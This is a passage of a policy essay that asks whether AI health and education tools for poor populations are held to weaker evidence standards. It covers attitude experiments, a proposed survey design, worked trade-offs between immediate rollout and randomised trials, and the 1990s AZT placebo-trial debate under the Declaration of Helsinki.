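Meyer's group answered this reply by asking the same people to rate all three options, so they could compare each person's rating of the test with that person's ratings of the policies. In *Objecting to Experiments Even While Approving of the Policies or Treatments They Compare* (2020), they report that some people still objected to the test while approving of both policies. So the reply explains part of the original pattern but probably not all of it.

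For AI programmes, the reply may matter more than the original finding. A trial of an AI tool usually compares having the tool with going without it, and the more promoters stress how badly people need help, the worse it seems to leave anyone out. If people judge a trial by its worst option, an equity appeal will make the trial look worse, even to people who don't object to experiments. None of these studies tested this prediction, but it follows from Mislavsky and colleagues' argument.

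It also suggests that funders can make trials more acceptable by presenting the lottery as a fair way to share a scarce service, such as Letrus's human markers in Espírito Santo.

### How officials respond to stories and results

Members of the public rarely authorise AI programmes, so experiments with officials are more informative. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff emailed about 7,300 US state legislators an invitation to a webinar on AI (*In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group got only basic details about the organisation that sent the email.

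The stories raised engagement by 30 per cent compared with the control emails, as much as the expert information did. Engagement meant clicking on a link, or signing up for or attending the webinar. The study does not show that a story made legislators ask for less proof, and the story of Williams's arrest might well have made them ask for more. Stories about social and ethical issues raised engagement as much as those about the economy or competition with China, so legislators would at least pay attention to an equity appeal.

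Schiff and Schiff found that legislatures with more staff and resources engaged much more than others. This fits the explanation that scrutiny is weak because there are too few people to do the checking.

Officials may read evaluation results too favourably. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023) reports a test that Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville ran with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank of how policymakers, development staff and researchers change their minds when they see such results. Participants changed their minds more after good news than after bad, and paid too little attention to how precise a result was.

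Both habits can mislead readers of the AI Consult trial in Nairobi. Its main estimate was that the tool cut treatment failures by nearly a quarter, but the estimate was uncertain and patients did not clearly benefit. Readers who ignore the uncertainty may remember the cut as an established result, while those who give more weight to good news may remember only that the notes improved.

This is the most relevant of the general studies because its participants do the kind of work that decides whether programmes for the poor go ahead. But Vivalt and Coville did not compare programmes for the poor with programmes for anyone else, so officials might be just as hopeful about other projects, such as a new motorway.

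### Designing the missing experiment

A direct test could use a tool like AI Consult, which checks clinicians' notes. Everyone would read the same account of what the tool does, what it costs and how good the patients' care is already. Other features would vary at random:

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Promised benefit | Better care for low-income patients; better care for patients in general; savings for the health service |
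| Evidence | Accuracy tests only; a trial showing better health; a trial showing no clear benefit |
| Without the tool | The same clinician works alone; the patient sees nobody |
| Promoter | A charity; a company |

Two existing experiments use methods that could test whether a good cause changes what people demand of AI deployments. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which people judged rules for AI that differed in several ways at once, so that researchers could separate the effect of each feature. *Fighting Poverty*, a registered survey experiment on anti-poverty programmes, shows one group a video about the conditions poor people live in and another group a video about effectiveness, so that researchers can tell whether need or results drive support.

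Two of the choices in the table matter most. The first is comparing the equity appeal with other attractive promises. Good news about energy savings also made people keener on AI, so a comparison with a bare description would show only that people like benefits. The second is stating what happens without the tool. Otherwise, readers who hear about poor patients may imagine a clinic with no doctor and reasonably accept weaker evidence.

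Participants would first say whether the health service should introduce the tool everywhere now. Their answers fit a simple equation:

approval = a + b × appeal + c × trial + d × (appeal × trial)

Here "appeal" is 1 if the description promises to help low-income patients and 0 if it promises the same help to patients in general. "Trial" is 1 if a trial has shown better health and 0 if there are only accuracy tests. To take invented figures:

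| | Accuracy tests only | Trial showing better health |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in general | 40% approve | 70% approve |
| Low-income patients | 52% approve | 74% approve |

In this example, b is 12 points and c is 30, so the appeal raises approval by 40 per cent as much as a successful trial does. The trial adds only 22 points when the appeal is present, so d is −8. A positive b means that people accept the untested tool more readily when it serves the poor, and a negative d means that a successful trial then makes less difference to their approval.

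A positive b would not prove that people were making a mistake, because they might care more about poor patients and accept a smaller chance of success to help them. Participants should therefore also estimate how likely the tool is to improve patients' health. If the existing care and the evidence are the same in both versions, the patients' income provides little information about whether the tool works. A higher estimate for poor patients would be good evidence that people were treating a good purpose as partial proof of a good result.

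The researchers could also ask participants what evidence the health service should require before expanding the tool. Asking whether the service should keep using it after a trial finds no benefit would test whether an appeal makes people more willing to excuse bad results. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports an experiment that compares descriptions of AI's benefits alone with descriptions that add a risk, such as the difficulty of contesting a decision. A similar comparison here would show whether an appeal still works once people know what could go wrong.

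The survey would be affordable. By the formula used for the Nairobi trial, detecting a 5-point difference in approval takes about 3,100 answers. Detecting a d of 5 points takes four times as many, or about 12,500. If each person judged five descriptions, the survey would need about 2,500 people, or somewhat more because one person's answers may be similar. At the 75 cents per participant that Brodeur and colleagues paid, 2,500 people would cost under $2,000 before the survey company's fees.

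Finding the right participants would be harder. Members of the public could show whether the effect exists, but the study would also need officials, funders and people who would use the service. These groups may respond differently, as claimants and non-claimants did when asked about welfare. Officials may say they want strong evidence and then approve a project without it.

A foundation could avoid that problem by running the experiment on its own grant reviews. With the reviewers' agreement, it could prepare two versions of some proposals, identical except for who would benefit, and assign them to reviewers at random. It would then compare the two versions' scores and how often reviewers asked for a trial. To protect applicants, it could use proposals it had already decided on.

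## Whether having no alternative justifies weaker evidence

The best argument for sometimes accepting weaker evidence for a tool that will serve the poor is that the tool is better than nothing. If patients would otherwise get no care, a tool that helps only some of them may be worth using right away, even though a hospital full of specialists should refuse it. This argument assumes that the patients have no other source of care and that the tool can't leave them worse off.

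### The case for a lower bar

*Is Digital Healthcare Better Than None?* gives the example of a person with high blood pressure in a low-income country who struggles to reach a clinic and pay for the journey. A solar-powered monitor and a simple app could send the person's readings to a health worker every day. Even if the monitor were sometimes wrong, the health worker would know more than with no readings.

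Many people have no alternative. *Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care* (2026) cites a projected worldwide shortage of about 10 million health workers by 2030, concentrated in the regions with the most disease. *Without an Exit Plan, AI Partnerships Risk Becoming the New Tied Aid* (George, 2026) reports that Rwanda has one health worker for every 1,000 patients, less than a quarter of WHO's threshold for a shortage. Training enough staff takes many years, so if a ministry turns down an imperfect tool, patients may get no help in the meantime.

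AI is also worth more where it supplies a missing skill. *Deus Sine Machina* describes how this could work in endoscopy, in which a doctor looks inside the gut with a camera. In a rich hospital, software that recognises low-risk growths saves some laboratory work. Where pathologists are so scarce that results take weeks, the same software could let the doctor remove such a growth and discard it without sending it to a laboratory, which could make a cancer screening programme possible for the first time.

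Wayan Vota, who later criticised the Gates Foundation for funding AI in schools before the evidence supported it, has gone furthest in applying this argument to health. Vota (2025) wrote that withholding generative AI from health systems in poorer countries would soon be "as morally indefensible as denying any other life-saving intervention". He pointed to a Microsoft system that was four times as accurate as physicians at 20 per cent lower cost. The Tony Blair Institute's *The Risk of Standing Still* projects that, if nothing changes, conditions that good, timely care could treat will kill more than 200 million people in low- and middle-income countries over 25 years.

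Those deaths show how much better care is needed. The harm from delaying a particular tool is the number of deaths it would prevent, which nobody knows before testing it. Accuracy is a poor substitute for that number. Microsoft tested its system on simulated cases. Bilal Mateen of PATH says in Global Washington's *AI with Accountability* that being more accurate than a doctor "isn't enough to assume that it will benefit patients".

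*Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* argues more carefully that people may have a right to medical AI, but only where evidence indicates that it improves a population's health compared with existing care. Existing care also involves mistakes and bias, so the AI doesn't have to be perfect. This is a good reason to accept a mediocre tool for patients without a doctor, but a ministry still needs evidence that the tool works at least that well.

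Demands for evidence can also be unfair. *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* warns that uniform technical and reporting standards could shut out rural clinics and clinics for poor patients, which often lack the staff to keep checking a model. It suggests keeping core protections, such as clinician review, while allowing simpler paperwork, phased audits and shared resources. A ministry or funder could follow this advice by paying for one good evaluation for many small clinics.

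### The case for a higher bar

Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher who has held a fellowship at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, warns that AI for good could become "a new method of innovation arbitrage". Innovation arbitrage means trying out a technology in a place with weak rules because stricter places would not allow it. The centre's *‘AI for Good’ shouldn’t become the new innovation arbitrage* (2025) quotes her warning and reports that she fears such projects can exploit under-resourced communities as test grounds for unproven technology. She says her own non-profit has found significant problems when developers launch well-intended tools without enough testing.

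A company that tests a tool on patients should at least learn whether it works. If the company puts the tool in every clinic and keeps no comparison group, it exposes patients to the risks of an experiment without finding this out.

Poor patients are also less able to protect themselves from a bad tool. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argued in 2024 that the harms of AI depend on where power lies and on who can "raise the alarm and achieve redress". In a well-staffed hospital, a second doctor or a laboratory may catch a wrong diagnosis, and the patient can complain or go elsewhere. A patient who has only the software may never learn that it was wrong. Having no alternative therefore increases the danger of wrong advice as well as the value of correct advice.

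The alternative to an AI tool is also rarely nothing at all. Someone with chest pain and no local doctor might borrow money and travel to a hospital, but may stay at home if a chatbot says the pain is indigestion. *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* accepts that the argument from unmet need has "real force", but replies that access to an unvalidated tool is not access to appropriate care. It would let some low-risk support spread on weaker evidence, but require much stronger evidence for software that diagnoses, treats or handles crises by itself. A study of chatbots used by humanitarian agencies, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, found that they often failed to deliver the promised benefits and risked leaking data and excluding the most marginalised people.

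An AI tool's advice does little if nobody can act on it. *Artificial intelligence in prehospital emergency care systems in low- and middle-income countries* questions the use of recommending a breathing tube when no one present can insert one, or when the hospital has no intensive care bed. *Building health systems capable of leveraging AI* goes further, saying that AI cannot work effectively or ethically without enough resources to provide effective health care. That claim is too broad, because tuberculosis software is useful without a radiologist if patients can get the laboratory test and the drugs.

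A tool that does no medical harm can still take money from something better. Mateen complains that advocates dismiss high costs by promising that AI will soon be cheaper. He writes that a country introducing a national screening programme has to pay today's price, which is often far too high for what the tool achieves. Think Global Health's *The Ethics of AI-Driven Health Projects in Africa* similarly argues that cuts in aid leave ministries able to afford fewer mistakes, though supporters of AI treat the cuts as a reason to hurry.

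Some people hold both views. ICTworks' *5 Questions to Ask of Every Digital Health AI Solution Design* argues that refusing to deploy AI in poorer countries has ethical drawbacks, but it also criticizes how people now use patients' deaths to justify expanding unproven tools.

### When waiting for evidence is worth it

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tool would serve 100,000 patients a year for ten years. It has a 50 per cent chance of averting 500 treatment failures a year, a 30 per cent chance of causing 500 a year and a 20 per cent chance of making no difference. If a ministry deploys the tool everywhere without testing it, the average number of failures averted is

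10 × (0.5 × 500 − 0.3 × 500) = 1,000

If the ministry instead runs a trial for a year and then uses the tool only if it helps, the average is

9 × 0.5 × 500 = 2,250

Running the trial means losing one year of possible benefit to avoid ten years of possible harm. If the tool could not do harm, the 30 per cent chance of harm would become a chance of no effect. Immediate use would then avert 10 × 0.5 × 500 = 2,500 failures, compared with 2,250 under the trial.

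These figures assume that the trial is free and always gives the right answer, that patients neither gain nor lose while it runs, and that the tool's effect stays the same for ten years. They give equal weight to each failure the tool causes and each failure it prevents. They also assume that a ministry that skips the trial never notices any harm and has no other use for the money.

Even a small chance of harm justifies the trial. With the chance of benefit held at 50 per cent, the two plans are equally good when the chance of harm is 5 per cent, so someone who wants to skip the trial must be more than 95 per cent sure that the tool won't cause harm on this scale. Few developers have evidence strong enough to support that confidence. Rethink Priorities' *AI for Health* reports that the most advanced health tools rarely have strong evidence behind them, and that the better-studied ones tend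 to use older kinds of AI.

A trial can also miss a real benefit. If that happened one time in five, a common allowance in planning trials, the average for testing first would fall from 2,250 to 1,800. Testing would still do better than immediate use if the tool might do harm, but it would fall further behind immediate use if the tool could not do harm.

Immediate use looks better if the ministry would notice harm and stop. In the first version of the example, each year of undetected use reduces the average by 150, so skipping the trial is better if the ministry would notice the harm within about 20 months. It is unlikely to notice a harm of this size that quickly. In the trial of AI Consult, which improved clinicians' notes without a clear benefit to patients, treatment failed for about 2 per cent of patients. A harmful tool that raised this to 2.5 per cent would cause 25 more failures a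 year in a clinic with 5,000 patients, and staff could easily blame a bad malaria season. Joffe and Truog, in *Equipoise and Randomization*, accept that doctors may recognise a dramatic benefit without a randomised trial, but say that most new treatments have small or moderate benefits.

Even if a ministry notices the harm, it may struggle to change supplier. George describes how free AI services can leave a ministry with data systems, skills and working habits that make switching harder. In May 2026, for instance, the AI company Anthropic and the Gates Foundation pledged $200 million over four years for health, education and other work. Anthropic's half consists of technical support and credits for its model, Claude. A government can still use another model, but it has a reason to choose Claude because of the credits.

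The assumption about money matters most for tools that seem harmless. Suppose the tool cannot hurt anyone, but its budget could instead pay for extra nurses who would reliably avert 100 failures a year. Immediate use of the tool still averts 2,500 on average. A ministry that tests first can employ the nurses during the trial year, and keep them if the tool turns out to be useless:

100 + 9 × (0.5 × 500 + 0.5 × 100) = 2,800

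Testing first is therefore again the better choice, even with no risk of harm. The "better than nothing" argument supports immediate use only when the tool is very unlikely to do harm and costs so little that it displaces almost nothing else.

### Starting with half the clinics

Besides giving a tool to all of its clinics or none, a ministry can start with half of them, chosen by lot. After the first year it can compare their patients with those at the other half, then extend the tool to the rest or withdraw it. The table gives the average number of failures averted over ten years, ignoring the cost of the tool.

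| Plan | Tool might do harm | Tool might do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| All clinics at once, no test | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| One-year trial, then use if it helps | 2,250 | 2,250 |
| Half the clinics by lottery, then all if it helps | 2,300 | 2,375 |

When the tool cannot do harm, waiting for the trial allows 250 failures that the tool would have averted, and the lottery prevents half of them. In practice, the lottery may lead to no more failures than an immediate rollout would. If staff could equip only half the clinics in the first year anyway, choosing them by lot would cause no more delay than choosing them another way.

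The lottery would also include enough patients. By the formula used for the Nairobi trial, detecting a rise in treatment failures from 2 to 2.5 per cent takes about 14,000 patients in each group. Splitting 100,000 patients equally would put 50,000 in each, enough even if randomising whole clinics tripled the number needed. The main expense would be following up the patients afterwards, which the ministry could reduce by tracking only a random sample.

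This works only if the ministry waits for the result and is willing to act on it. Peru's government decided to give its comparison schools laptops after the study, whatever the results. Promoters may press for the remaining clinics to join early, and people who dislike experiments may object to the lottery even though they would accept a slow rollout in which officials chose the clinics.

### The HIV trials of the 1990s

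A lottery deliberately leaves some patients without a tool, and doctors have argued before about when that is acceptable in poor countries. By the mid-1990s they knew that a long course of the drug AZT cut the chance of a pregnant woman passing HIV to her baby by two-thirds, but it cost about $800 per woman. Researchers wanted to know whether a short course late in pregnancy, costing about $50, would also work. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Tuskegee Redux?*, they ran trials with about 17,000 women, mostly in southern Africa and Thailand, and generally gave the comparison group a placebo.

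Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe, two doctors at the American consumer group Public Citizen, attacked the trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in September 1997. Public Citizen's *Crucial Data Ignored in Justifying Placebo Studies* says that they objected to 15 studies, nine of them funded by the US government, in which some women received no AZT. They argued that researchers had largely ignored safer ways to answer the question. The main alternative was to give the comparison group the long course and see how close the short course came to matching it.

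The journal printed a supporting editorial, *The Ethics of Clinical Research in the Third World* (Angell, 1997). Angell wrote that a trial is ethical only if there is no good reason to think one of its treatments is better than the other, a condition known as equipoise. On this view, when an effective treatment exists, the comparison group must get it. The sponsors had replied that women at the trial sites would normally get no preventive treatment, so the placebo group lost nothing. Angell compared this with a defence of the Tuskegee study, that the men in it would probably have gone untreated anyway. In that study, the US Public Health Service followed 412 poor Black men with untreated syphilis from 1932 to 1972, long after penicillin could have cured them.

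She thought a good purpose made such lapses more likely. She wrote that when a study could help a great many future patients, researchers can cross the line "with the most altruistic of motives". This is close to the hypothesis about equity appeals, except that she was worried about protecting people in trials rather than about the evidence for a programme.

Harold Varmus and David Satcher replied two weeks later in *Ethical complexities of conducting research in developing countries* (1997). They ran the National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the two US agencies sponsoring the trials. They called the comparison with Tuskegee unfair and argued that trials in poor countries must look for treatments the population could realistically get. The long course, they argued, cost too much, and nobody had shown that it worked under local conditions. They said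 a placebo group would give a definite answer about whether the short course was safe and effective there.

An example with invented figures supports their last point. Suppose 16 per cent of babies were infected after the short course and 8 per cent after the long one. A health ministry would learn that the cheap short course was worse than the long one, which it couldn't afford. It would still have to guess how many babies would have been infected without any treatment, which it needs to know before spending $50 per woman on the short course. An essay in Time reported that African scientists had chosen the placebo design for this reason and because the long course was impractical as well as unaffordable. It also cited Edward Mbidde, a Ugandan doctor who objected to Western views being imposed.

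But getting that answer meant leaving the women in the placebo groups untreated, so more of their babies were infected. If a quarter of untreated mothers pass on the virus, 1,000 women on placebo would have about 250 infected babies. According to The New York Review of Books, the first trial to report, in February 1998, found that the short course cut transmission by 40 to 50 per cent. At that rate, it would have prevented 100 to 125 of those infections. The long course would have prevented about 165 if it worked as well as in the original research.

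At least one team, from Johns Hopkins University, decided to drop the placebo for 300 women in Ethiopia and planned to give everyone some AZT. Public Citizen took this as an admission that a useful trial didn't need a placebo. The change shows that these researchers thought their study was still worth doing, but it doesn't show that the study would answer the ministry's question as well without a placebo.

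Neither side treated the women's poverty as a reason to accept weaker evidence. Varmus and Satcher wanted local proof of a treatment that already worked elsewhere, and accepted weaker protection for the women in the trials to get it. The critics wanted the same protection as in rich countries, but were readier to act before the proof was complete. In a later letter, Public Citizen said the greatest cause of avoidable infections was governments' failure to introduce short courses five years earlier. At that time, the placebo trials had not yet shown that short courses worked.

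### What the Declaration of Helsinki says now

Angell relied on the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people. The version in force in 1997 said that every patient in a study, including those in a comparison group, should get the "best proven" method. The association has since changed the rule on placebos several times. Its *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki* says the 2000 revision supported placebos only where no proven treatment existed. The James Lind Library, which documents the history of treatment trials, says that by 2004 the text also allowed them for "compelling and scientifically sound methodological reasons". The library calls the changes unhelpful.

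The current version, the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), says that researchers must test a new treatment against the best proven one, with two exceptions:

- No proven treatment exists.
- Researchers have a compelling scientific reason to use something else, and the people who miss the best treatment face no added risk of serious or irreversible harm as a result.

The text makes no exception for poverty. HIV infection in a baby is serious and irreversible, so researchers would find it very hard to justify the placebo trials under this text, however useful the results.

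The same rule is easy to follow for most AI tools. A trial like the one in Nairobi doesn't withhold anything of proven benefit, because patients in the comparison group keep the care they already had. The old dispute could return once a trial has shown that some AI tool saves lives. Researchers who wanted to test a cheaper version in a poor country would then have to decide whether to give the comparison group the proven one.

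The declaration also recognises that leaving people out of research can harm them. Researchers must weigh that harm against the risks of including them. They may study especially vulnerable groups only if the research responds to those groups' needs and the groups stand to benefit from it. Before a trial starts, sponsors must arrange to provide a successful treatment afterwards to participants who still need it, unless an ethics committee approves an exception. A phased rollout meets this condition if the ministry has set aside the money for the clinics that wait.

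One paragraph of the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki comes close to accepting the "better than nothing" argument. It covers the use of an unproven treatment for an individual patient when the approved options are inadequate and the patient cannot join a trial. Doctors must first take expert advice, weigh the risks and get the patient's informed consent, and researchers should then study whether the treatment is safe and works. A ministry equipping 1,000 clinics with an AI tool could hardly claim that a trial was impossible, since it could run one by choosing at random which clinics receive the tool.

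However, the declaration applies only to research. A ministry that tests a tool by randomising its clinics has to get approval from an ethics committee, register the study and publish the results even if they are disappointing. The declaration requires none of this if the ministry gives the untested tool to every clinic and measures nothing.
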